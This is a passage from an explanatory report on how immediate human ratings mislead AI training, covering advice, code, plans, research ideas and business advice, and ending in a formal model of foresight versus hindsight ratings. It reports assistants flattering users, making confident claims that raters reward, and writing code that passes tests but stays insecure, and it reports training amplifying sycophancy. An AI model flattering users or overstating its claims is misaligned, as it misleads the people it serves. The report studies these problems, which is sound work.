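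Participants had also rated the advice straight after the conversation. Their stated intention to follow it and their surprise at what the chatbot had suggested both predicted who would report following it, but their ratings of its value did not. Intention is therefore of some use in predicting later behaviour, which supports Cheng and colleagues' use of it, but not in predicting whether the behaviour turns out well.

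Later ratings of advice can also change for reasons unrelated to how the advice turned out. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. Some models had information about the participant, from a survey or from earlier conversations, and others had none. Repeated use had more effect than this information on how useful and competent the model seemed and how close people felt to it. Someone who calls an assistant useful on the fifth day may do so partly because they have got used to it.

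### When comfort is what the user wanted

A reasonable objection is that comfort has value of its own. Someone who writes to an assistant at two in the morning after a funeral may want company, not a plan. If the reply makes the night easier, it has done what the user wanted, and a rating given right after reading it measures the outcome almost directly. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 391 people discussed a personal situation with an affirming or a neutral model. They felt more emotionally supported by the affirming model and rated its practical advice no worse.

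Experts sometimes favour the models too. *When AI Gives Advice*, published in 2025, reports two studies with 210 participants in total, in which experts compared advice from language models with top-voted advice from Reddit. The experts ranked the models higher overall, and on both effectiveness and warmth. Experts are less likely than users to mistake flattery for good advice, but they too were judging text, and their effectiveness rankings reflected how effective they expected the advice to be.

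Comfort and honesty need not conflict as much as they appear to in the ratings. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, endorsing participants' behaviour affected whether they felt in the right and were willing to make amends, but a warm tone had no significant effect on either. An assistant could therefore tell the man that the quarrel sounds painful without telling him that his sister is overreacting. Anderson and colleagues also distinguish supporting someone's feelings from endorsing their version of events, but a rater who gives one overall score cannot rate the two separately.

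Overruling what people say they like also risks paternalism. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that high ratings for disempowering conversations might reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, and that deferring is not always harmful. They also think that in an acute crisis, immediate safety and support should come before concerns about a user's independence. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them, and would let them overrule its objections. A user who knowingly chooses comfort can reasonably claim that his high rating is correct, as long as his choice does not harm anyone else.

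## Code whose defects appear after it is accepted

Code can pass every check its author thought of and still fail months later. Training on something better than a first impression is therefore harder for code than one might expect, given that programmers can run code before accepting it, unlike advice about a family quarrel, which nobody can try out before following.

Suppose a company's website lets customers download reports from a folder called `/safedir`. A programmer asks an assistant for a Python function that opens files in that folder and refuses to open any others. The assistant writes:

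```python
def open_report(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(path)
```

The function opens the file if the path begins with `/safedir` and otherwise returns nothing. The programmer reads it and sees nothing wrong. Her two tests pass: the function returns the file for `/safedir/march.txt` and nothing for `/etc/passwd`, a system file that lists the machine's user accounts. A colleague approves the code, and the company puts it on its website.

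Weeks later, someone requests `/safedir/../etc/passwd`. The function accepts this path because it begins with `/safedir`. But `..` means the parent folder, so the function opens the list of accounts, which is outside `/safedir`. The fault was there from the start, but neither test used a path containing `..`.

### Which faults each check can find

Software teams usually keep their code in a shared repository. A developer proposes a change as a pull request, other developers review it, and someone merges it into the shared code. If the change causes trouble, the team can revert (undo) it. The table lists the checks in roughly the order in which their results arrive.

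| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | A misunderstood request, visible mistakes in the logic | Cases the reader doesn't think of |
| Running it | Crashes, missing libraries, wrong results for the input tried | Wrong results for other inputs |
| Tests | Wrong results for any input in the tests, damage to older features that have tests | Untested inputs, code that is hard to change |
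| Review | Known security mistakes, needless complexity, poor fit with the project | Faults the reviewer overlooks or that depend on live data |
| Merging | Clashes with other developers' changes | Faults in parts that nobody has used yet |
| Reverts and fixes | Failures that users notice and report | Failures that nobody has triggered or noticed |
| Security testing and attacks | Failures on inputs chosen to cause harm | Weaknesses nobody has looked for |
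| Maintenance | The cost of understanding and changing the code | The cost of changes nobody has needed yet |

A reviewer who knew about `..` could have caught the fault in `open_report` on the first day, but some problems cannot appear until later. If the company moves its reports to `/data/reports`, the function will reject every file until someone finds the old folder name and changes it.

### Working code and secure code

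The file-opening task comes from an early experiment, reported in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). Forty-seven people, most of them students, worked on a set of security-related programming tasks, and the paper analyses five of the tasks. Thirty-three participants had an assistant based on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and the other 14 worked without one. Everyone could run their code and search the web. One participant received a function that checked only how the path began, as `open_report` does, and submitted it.

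Only 12% of the participants with the assistant wrote a secure solution to this task, compared with 29% of those without it. The two groups did about equally well at opening the files they were supposed to open, so running the code on an ordinary path would not have revealed the difference in security.

Participants with the assistant also rated their own answers as more secure, on average, in all five tasks. On the file task, those who wrote insecure solutions reported more trust in the assistant (an average of 4.0) than those who wrote secure ones (1.5). In another task, a participant ran the assistant's code, added a missing library after reading the error message, and wrote tests. The tests passed, but the answer was insecure, and the tests checked only whether the code worked.

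Perry and colleagues' study was small and tested a model that is long outdated. When they pooled the tasks and controlled for experience and security training, the assistant's effect on security fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.056). The study provides better evidence that people can mistake working code for secure code than it does about how often assistants cause security faults today.

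### Code that passes tests but not review

Developers often compare models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems reported in real open-source projects. A model writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, and a program runs tests to check whether the patch solves the problem. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares these test results with the judgement of project maintainers.

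METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch.

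The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though all of them had previously been merged. METR scaled the models' results to this baseline. After that adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' average score was about 24 percentage points lower when based on maintainers' decisions than when based on test results.

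Some of the rejected patches did not solve the reported problem or broke other parts of the program, and the tests did not catch these failures. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A user might never notice these flaws, but the next developer to edit the file might.

The models had one attempt at each problem, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to comments and try again. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and newer models may do better. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, although the researchers told them the patches had passed tests.

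Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that the tests in a pull request can be too strict because they were written to check one particular change, so they may reject a different but equally correct solution. In a small check by METR, the tests had rejected valid patches for one of 27 problems.

A maintainer's decision to merge is still an immediate rating, although an expert one. Nobody deployed the patches in this experiment, so it is unknown how many of the accepted ones would have failed later or how many of the rejected ones would have worked for years.

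### More code than reviewers can read

Reviewers find fewer faults when they have less time for each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

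By the end, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. AI probably did not cause the whole increase. After controlling for changes that affected the entire company in a given month, He and colleagues estimated that AI use had raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level.

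The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

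The pattern is less clear in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses code review in AI-related repositories from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors may account for it.

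### What a flat revert rate leaves out

Despite the lighter review, He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which they describe as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. In the one or two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature.

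If the new code had often broken the product at once, the company would probably have had to undo much more of it. The flat rate is good evidence against that. It is weaker evidence about faults that take longer to appear, because a revert happens only if a change is defective, someone discovers the defect, and the team decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. As a formula,

$$\text{revert rate} = d \times q \times u$$

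where $d$ is the share of changes with a serious defect, $q$ is the share of those defects that someone discovers, and $u$ is the share of discovered defects that lead to a revert.

Suppose 6% of changes have a serious defect, people discover half of these, and the team reverts a third of the changes with a known defect. The revert rate is 1%. Now suppose 9% have a serious defect but people discover only a third of them, perhaps because reviewers and testers are busier. The revert rate is still 1%, but the share of changes with an undiscovered defect has doubled from 3% to 6%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real values of $d$ or $q$ at the company.

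Growth in the number of pull requests also makes the revert rate harder to interpret. A revert in April may undo a change from February, but the April rate divides April's reverts by April's larger number of pull requests. Repair work can also grow while the rate stays flat. At the usage levels of April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that each developer produced 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts.

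The measure also doesn't link each revert to the change it undid. It gives the share of all pull requests that were reverts, not the share of AI-written changes that people later reverted. Developers may also have used AI for safer changes. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cover short periods and miss defects, incidents and maintainability, so they don't rule out a decline in quality.

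### How long AI-written code lasts

Other researchers follow individual lines of code after a merge to see how soon someone changes them. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested whether AI-written code is disposable, meaning that developers merge it quickly and soon have to rewrite it. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects and compared code from AI agents with human code in the same project. An agent here is a system, such as GitHub Copilot or Devin, that can carry out a programming task and open a pull request.

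There was no evidence that developers changed agent code sooner than human code. When each pull request had equal weight, developers were 17% less likely at any given moment to change an agent's line than a human's (hazard ratio 0.83). There was no difference in the first two weeks. When each line had equal weight, a few enormous pull requests dominated the result, and the overall difference was not statistically significant.

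Rahman and colleagues point out that a line may stay unchanged because it works or because nobody has found its fault. The lines of `open_report` would have counted as survivors until someone sent the harmful path. The researchers therefore also examined why developers changed code. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits (saved sets of changes) that altered agent code and 32.5% of those that altered human code. The difference is small, but neither figure includes defects that nobody had found by the end of 2025.

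Other studies had different results. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) describe a study by Xia and Miller, who found that developers changed agent code about as often as human code overall but fixed bugs in it more often (hazard ratio 1.49). Popescu and colleagues found that lines written by humans lasted longer than lines written by any of the agents they studied.

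Rahman and colleagues analysed the survival of lines in their own dataset in 88 ways to see how much of the disagreement came from methods. For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, the result nearly always went in the same direction. Developers appeared to change this code sooner than human code only when the researchers counted blocks of added lines instead of single lines and tracked them by line number. For Devin, which works more independently, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed earlier changes when the researchers treated each line as independent evidence. Only three did when they accounted for the fact that one commit often alters many lines in the same project. The extra bug fixes that Xia and Miller reported also depended on how the researchers classified commits.

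Lines of code are also deleted for reasons unrelated to their quality. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) traced 32.5 million lines in 120 TypeScript projects. In a sample of these, about a quarter were deleted with their whole file or in a large deletion, often because a team had dropped or replaced a feature. About a fifth were deleted in small local edits, which are more likely to concern the line itself. Anyone who trains a model on whether users keep its code (a method covered in a later section) would need to separate these cases.

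### Faults that stay in the code

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, identified about 302,600 commits by five AI coding assistants in 6,299 public repositories. They checked the code before and after each commit with static analysis, which searches for suspicious patterns without running the code. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, for a total of 484,366 issues.

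Most issues (89.3%) were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but may never cause a failure. Another 28,931 could make a program fail, and 22,687 were possible security weaknesses. The most common of these weaknesses, with 8,677 cases, was careless handling of file paths, which can let a user reach files outside the intended folder, as in `open_report`.

In the latest versions of the repositories, 22.7% of the trackable issues remained. The proportion was similar for issues less than three months old (21.3%) and more than nine months old (22.8%). If developers removed issues at a steady rate, a smaller share of the older ones should have remained. Developers may fix many issues soon after they are introduced and leave most of the rest, although the comparison is limited because the older and newer issues came from different commits.

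In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, for example, Devin added a call that used an undefined variable, `cache`, so the program would fail whenever it reached that line. A maintainer fixed the fault 42 days later, but anyone who ran that part of the program or used a static analysis tool would have found it immediately.

Liu and colleagues found that AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. The study had no comparison group of human commits, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better. A suspicious pattern is not always exploitable, and about 14% of 99 manually checked issues were false alarms.

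Evidence is mixed on whether AI-written code is harder to maintain. A controlled experiment cited by He and colleagues found no penalty when developers built on code that others had written with AI help. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 807 repositories that had adopted the coding tool Cursor, where development sped up only temporarily but the increase in code complexity lasted.

### From writing code to releasing it

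Faults that depend on real use can appear only after release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and develop code. Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete a line as the programmer types. The cumulative increase reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own.

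According to MIT Sloan's account of the research, coding activity rose 180%, but the number of projects rose only 50% and releases only 30%. More new apps reached the app stores, without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work people still have to do between writing code and releasing it, and they estimate that AI can replace human effort in this process only to a limited extent.

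The extra code that wasn't released was not necessarily faulty. Some may have been waiting for review, and some may have been an experiment that nobody intended to release. Still, a developer who judged a coding model by the number of accepted changes would greatly overestimate how much more software reached users. Faults also have fewer chances to appear in an app that few people download.

### How far tests can replace a rater's impression

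Running the code is better than asking a rater whether it looks right, for any behaviour that a test covers. Letting raters run the code is not enough by itself. The programmers Kabir and colleagues studied could do that and still failed to recognise 39% of wrong answers. A rater has to think of the input that exposes a defect, which a good set of tests already includes.

Tests can also reveal such defects earlier. After the incident with `open_report`, the programmer could add a test with `..` in the path and make the function work out the file's true location before checking it. A developer training a coding model could include the same test and reward the model only for code that passes. The reward could also include static analysis, which would catch undefined variables like the one in Firecrawl.

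But the repaired function might still open `/safedir-old/keys.txt`, because that path also begins with `/safedir`. Each new test covers only the inputs its author thought of, and developers who reward a model for passing tests don't reward it for handling the others. Better checking during training might also leave faults that are harder for people to see. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, described in a later section, training made wrong programs harder for people to catch.

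Some faults appear only after code is accepted, even with careful tests and review. A program may fail only with the data or traffic of a live service, or when another company changes a system the program relies on. An attacker may find an input that no tester considered. How hard the code is to maintain depends on what people later want to change, so reviewers can only estimate it until someone tries to make those changes.

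## Plans judged before and after they are carried out

Plans allow a more direct test than code or personal advice because the rating and the result concern the same text. Researchers can ask people to rate a plan when they read it, have someone carry it out, and then score the result.

Suppose an assistant writes two plans for people who want to run ten kilometres. Plan A has three short runs a week, and plan B has four, one of them long and slow. Most people who read both prefer A because it looks manageable. A researcher could check their judgement by having some runners follow each plan and timing them in a race. But if the runners choose their own plans, those on A might finish faster because fitter runners chose it.

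A runner's result depends on more than the plan. In a simple model,

$$y_{ij} = p_i + s_j + m_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the result when person $j$ follows plan $i$, $p_i$ is how good the plan is for people on average, $s_j$ is the person's skill, $m_{ij}$ is how well the plan suits the person, and $e_{ij}$ is luck. Someone who compares the two plans on paper estimates the difference in $p_i$, but the race measures the whole sum.

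Random assignment solves part of this problem. If the researcher assigns each runner a plan by coin toss, regardless of preference, the two groups should be about equally fit and equally lucky, provided they are large enough. Having every runner try both plans would not work, because a runner who has finished plan A is fitter when she starts plan B.

A coin toss doesn't help with $m_{ij}$, the match between plan and person. Plan B's long run might help experienced runners and injure beginners. The researcher could then find almost no average difference between the plans, even though the choice matters a lot to both kinds of runner.

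### Plans people preferred and plans that helped them

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, used this design with questions that have definite answers. They had four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, write two plans for each of 300 questions. Half the questions were arithmetic word problems and half were trivia questions that require several look-ups. The plans described the steps without giving any answers.

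The 126 participants were university students and people from online forums. Most first saw both plans for a question and picked the one they thought would help them answer it more accurately and quickly. The website then showed them one of the two at random, regardless of their choice, one step at a time. They had three minutes to answer, with a calculator for arithmetic and a search tool for trivia. The researchers recorded whether the first answer was right and how long it took. They collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 executions.

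The plan that most people preferred was also the more helpful one for 52% of the arithmetic questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions. With 150 questions of each kind, choosing by coin toss would usually give between 42% and 58%. The website had asked participants which plan would help, so they were not just reporting which one they liked.

The majority's favourite was no guide to which plan would help the group, and participants' own choices were mostly no guide to which would help them personally. The website assigned plans regardless of these choices, so Balepur and colleagues could compare how participants did with each plan. Participants were mostly as accurate and as fast with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had picked.

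Models were not much better at choosing the more helpful plan. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, picked it 58.7% of the time for arithmetic and 56.3% for trivia, and six reward models scored between 51% and 60%. On trivia, all six reward models matched people's preferences (60% to 66%) more often than they picked the plan that helped people more (51% to 53%). On arithmetic, only two did. The best predictor in the study was how well the trivia plans worked when a GPT-4o agent carried them out. The plan that worked better for the agent also worked better for people 62.7% of the time.

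#### Separating the plan from the person

Each plan had only eight or nine executions on average, so the better solvers could easily have received one plan more often than the other by chance. Balepur and colleagues corrected for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In simplified form, their model of accuracy is

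$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)\big)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the person's skill, $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of answering the question with that plan, and $\gamma_i$ is how sharply the plan separates strong solvers from weak ones. The function $\sigma$ is the same one that reward models use, so if $\gamma_i$ is 1, a person whose skill is one point above the difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly. A similar formula covers the time taken, for correct answers only.

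Both plans in a pair are for the same question, so the one with the lower difficulty is more helpful. The method works because participants answered an average of about 35 questions each, enough to give a fair idea of their skill. Simple averages of accuracy and time, with no correction for skill, led to the same conclusion about preferences.

Eight or nine executions are too few to reliably show which of two similar plans is better, so some of the researchers' labels are probably wrong. Even a perfect judge of plans would have disagreed with those labels. Comparing picked and rejected plans avoids this problem, but it does not show whether people failed to recognise the better plan or many of the pairs contained two plans of about the same quality. In either case, training a model on these preferences would have taught it little about which plans help.

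#### What made a plan attractive

Participants preferred plans with fewer and shorter steps. On trivia they also preferred plans that repeated words from the question, and on arithmetic they preferred plans with a less varied vocabulary, perhaps because "find x, then find y" looks well organised. Five such features together explained about 12% of the variation in people's preferences for arithmetic plans and 14% for trivia plans. The same features explained 37% and 58% of the variation in the models' preferences, but almost none of the variation in how much the plans helped.

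Shorter trivia plans did help people more, so participants were partly right to favour them. The models preferred plans with more steps, which tended to help people less.

Balepur and colleagues also read the 129 questions for which most people had preferred the less helpful plan. One question was which country the sport played by the Auckland Aces comes from. Most people chose a plan to look this up in a single search, but when a participant tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page about the Super Smash competition. The other plan was to split the task into two searches, and everyone who followed it got the answer. Someone reading the plans could hardly have predicted how the search tool would respond.

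In another question, people had to work out how many three-pointers a basketball player averages if she scores 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-pointers in each game. The popular plan was to work with totals for all 15 games and divide at the end. The other plan was to divide 345 by 15 first, giving 23 points a game, then subtract 4 for free throws and 10 for two-pointers, leaving 9 points, or three three-pointers. Both methods are correct, but only 30% of people got the right answer with the popular plan, while everyone did with the other. People may have made fewer mistakes with the second plan because the numbers were smaller.

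In a sample of 100 failed attempts by people and by the GPT-4o agent, most failures came from mistakes in carrying out a correct step. One participant had to multiply a price by the number of letters in "Jessica" and counted six instead of seven. A program that checked only whether a plan was correct would have approved many of the plans that people failed with.

### Research ideas before and after the research

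Many plans take weeks or months to carry out. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested ideas for research projects on language models. In an earlier study, experts had given higher scores to written ideas from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet than to those from human researchers. For the new study, 43 researchers carried out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas, spending an average of 103 hours each.

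Each researcher chose a topic, and Si and colleagues then gave them a random idea on it without revealing its source. The researchers could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They submitted their code and a short paper. Four or five of the 58 expert reviewers scored each finished project, also without knowing the idea's source.

The table gives the average scores out of 10.

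| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Change | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores also fell significantly more on every measure. With only 43 ideas, however, none of the differences after execution is statistically significant. The AI ideas clearly lost their lead, but the study can't establish that the human ideas were better.

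Different reviewers scored the ideas before and after they were carried out. If the second group was stricter, both AI and human ideas would have scored lower, which may be why the human ideas' overall score also fell. Strictness alone would not explain why the AI ideas' overall score fell three times as far.

The uneven fall in scores matters for training because a reward model learns only from the differences between scores. Overrating every idea equally would do no harm, but reviewers overrated one source much more than the other. A model trained on the first set of scores would have learned to write more like the AI system, whose ideas turned out no better. In most cases, scores before and after the ideas were carried out were also only weakly correlated. Among the AI ideas, those that had excited reviewers most on paper tended to excite them less once they were carried out.

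Part of the fall in scores may have come from reviewers understanding the ideas better, rather than from the results, because the second group had a paper and working code to read. Running an experiment doesn't make an idea less new, yet the AI ideas lost a full point for novelty. More careful reading at the start might have lowered some of the scores without anyone spending 103 hours on a project.

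#### One researcher for each idea

Only one researcher carried out each idea, so nobody can tell whether a project's low score was due to the idea or the researcher. Si and colleagues could therefore only compare averages for the two groups, relying on random assignment to make the researchers in each group similar. Their checks showed that the two groups had published about the same number of papers (15.3 and 14.3 on average). Reviewers also gave their projects nearly identical marks for faithfulness to the original idea (6.48 and 6.42 out of 10) and code quality (3.58 out of 5 for both).

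The groups still differed somewhat. Researchers with human ideas spent an average of 113 hours on them, compared with 94 for AI ideas, and the extra time may have improved their results. Those with AI ideas said they knew their topics slightly better. Another 23 people started the task but did not finish, nearly all for personal reasons. One, however, had received an idea too vague to carry out. Si and colleagues ended that project and excluded it, so the scores do not include this failure.

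### The same advice, different profits

The match between plan and person matters most in a field experiment on business advice. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya, who ran businesses such as farms, food stalls and internet cafés. About half received a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp, which answered each business question with three to five suggestions. The others received links to standard business guides, which earlier research had found people rarely use. Nobody rated the suggestions before the owners acted on them, so this is not a full before-and-after test, but the researchers surveyed the owners' profits and revenue three times beforehand and four times afterwards.

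The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on profits and revenue. But when the researchers split the owners by how well their businesses had been doing before the experiment, those in the lower half did nearly 10% worse with the assistant than similar owners without it, while those in the upper half may have done more than 15% better. The evidence is stronger for the loss (p = 0.02 after correction for multiple tests) than for the gain (p = 0.09).

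Comparing owners with others who had started at a similar level removes most of the effect of skill. Successful owners would probably have earned more anyway, but so would the successful owners in the control group. The remaining difference is the assistant's effect on each kind of owner.

#### Choosing from a list of suggestions

The two groups had asked similar questions. Otis and colleagues trained a program to tell from an owner's messages whether the business had been doing well or badly, and it was right 49% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the larger group. The assistant's replies to the two groups were just as hard to tell apart.

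The owners differed in which suggestions they used. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, explains that everyone received generic ideas, such as lowering prices or buying advertising, alongside more specific ones. When weaker performers later described changes to their businesses, 41% of those without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among those who had it. Discounts and advertising reduce profits unless they bring in enough new sales. Stronger performers more often described changes that fitted their own business. One began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

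This explanation is plausible but tentative, because Otis and colleagues developed it after seeing the profit figures. It also differs from the one they gave in a December 2023 abstract, which attributed the losses to weaker performers asking for help with harder problems.

Asking the owners about the advice might not have revealed the losses. In follow-up surveys, owners answered questions about the quality and relevance of the business advice they had received. According to the online appendix by Otis and colleagues, the assistant had no consistent effect on the answers in either group, even though profits had risen in one and fallen in the other. But the questions covered advice from every source, including friends and suppliers, so they were an imprecise measure of what owners thought of the assistant.

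#### One score for every user

A reward model gives a reply one score, regardless of who will use it. Whether this is a problem in the Kenyan case depends on why the weaker performers lost money. If price cuts hurt nearly every small shop, well-informed raters could mark the suggestion down, and a single score would work for everyone. If price cuts suit some shops, the right score depends on the shop, and the reward model needs information about the shop to give it. Its only input is the conversation, and the owners' messages gave little sign of who would do well.

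The score could also depend on which suggestions the reader follows. Suppose a reply contains four poor suggestions and one excellent one. An experienced owner picks the excellent one and earns more, while a less experienced owner tries two of the others and loses money. They could truthfully report opposite results from the same reply. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because owners chose which suggestions to follow. A cleaner test would randomly assign single suggestions to strong and weak performers.

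The support people get while carrying out a plan could also change the result. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that AI advice needs expertise to go with it, and that there is some evidence that human coaches can provide it. If the same advice loses money without a coach and makes money with one, a poor outcome is weak evidence that the advice was poor. Developers who collect outcomes from ordinary users have no control group to help them separate the effect of the advice from the effect of support.

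No direct replication of these three studies appears to have been published by October 2026. The closest work is a trial in Kampala, registered in June as *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026). It gives 166 small-business owners a customised assistant and compares their sales and profits with those of 166 others. The owners have the assistant until mid-November 2026, and the registry lists no results yet. The public registration includes no plan to compare owners by their earlier profits, which would be needed to check the Kenyan finding.

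## Why immediate ratings favour answers that promise too much

When raters often misjudge plans, as in Balepur and colleagues' experiment, their ratings give a model little to learn from, but they bias it only if the mistakes tend in the same direction. Liang and colleagues argue that this happens when people rate advice. A response can raise the rater's expectations, and the responses that raise them furthest above the actual outcome get higher ratings than they deserve. Training then makes the model produce more responses of that kind.

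### What the rater expects and what the user gets

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a shop's chatbot about a particular set. Liang and colleagues define her utility as a sum over what happens after the conversation:

$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t; \theta)$$

The conversation ends at step $k$, and the sum covers that step and the $N$ steps after it. At each step $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the world (for instance, which television she owns and what it can do), $a_t$ is what she does, and $\theta$ is what she wants. The function $r$ gives her benefit at that step. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later benefits count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a benefit ten steps later counts about a third as much.

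The foresight value is the rater's estimate of this sum when the conversation ends:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim b(\cdot \mid z_k)}\big[EU(s_k, z_k)\big]$$

Here $z_k$ is her state of mind after the conversation, including anything the chatbot has led her to believe. The term $b(\cdot \mid z_k)$ is her belief, meaning the probability she gives to each possible state of the world, such as the television having 8K or lacking it. $EU(s_k, z_k)$ is the utility to expect if the world really is in state $s_k$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those states, weighted by her belief. (Both this formula and the next leave out $\theta$, which doesn't change.)

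The hindsight value uses different probabilities:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim P^W(\cdot \mid z_k^W)}\big[EU(s_k, z_k)\big]$$

$P^W$ gives the probabilities according to a world model, and $z_k^W$ is the information available to that model, which need not include anything the chatbot said. The customer's state of mind $z_k$ still appears inside $EU$ because it affects what she does next. If she is sure that the set has 8K, she is more likely to buy it, but her certainty has no effect on the resolution of the set that arrives.

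A world model can be wrong about the television too. Liang and colleagues point out that its errors don't depend on the chatbot's claims, so exaggerating would not earn the chatbot a better score. They use this property in a training method that shows raters simulated outcomes.

### A confident answer and a cautious one

Suppose the shop's listing doesn't give the resolution, and 40% of similar TVs have 8K. If the customer gets a cautious answer, that the resolution is unknown, she buys nothing and her utility is 0. If she gets a confident answer, that the TV has 8K, she buys it, and her utility is +1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false. The confident answer is therefore worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average.

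A rater who completely believes the confident answer expects +1 from it and 0 from the cautious answer. By the Bradley–Terry formula, such raters choose the confident answer 73% of the time.

If the raters instead know how each purchase turned out, they choose the confident answer 73% of the time when the set has 8K and 27% of the time when it doesn't. Overall, they choose it 0.4 × 73% + 0.6 × 27%, or about 45%, of the time. The majority label therefore switches to the cautious answer, which is better on average.

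The label becomes wrong once the answer raises the rater's estimate of the chance of 8K from 40% to just over 50%, well short of complete belief. A rater who thinks the chance is 60% expects +0.2, and raters like her choose the confident answer about 55% of the time.

Raters who know the outcomes can still favour the answer that is worse on average. Suppose an answer gains one point nine times out of ten and loses 20 points the tenth time. It is worth −1.1 on average, yet raters who saw the outcomes would still choose it over an answer worth 0 about 66% of the time, because a bad outcome can lose it only one comparison, however large the loss.

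### How training turns an error into a direction

One wrong label does little harm, but many such labels teach the reward model, and through it the assistant, to favour confident answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how far this shifts an assistant's behaviour. Their subject is agreement with a user's mistaken beliefs, but the formula holds for any trait a response can have:

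$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)$$

Here $g$ is 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, so the left side is the change in the share of responses with the trait. The reward model's score is $r$, $\beta$ is how strongly training pushes towards high scores, and $Z$ is a positive number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if responses with the trait tend to have higher values of $e^{\beta r}$ than those without it. Training makes the trait more common if the covariance is positive and less common if it is negative.

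The table applies this to the television. Before training, the assistant gives the confident answer half the time. A reward model fitted to the immediate ratings scores that answer one point above the cautious answer, while a reward model fitted to the known outcomes scores it about 0.19 points below.

| Strength of training, β | Confident answers, immediate ratings | Average utility | Confident answers, known outcomes | Average utility |
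|---|---|---|---|---|
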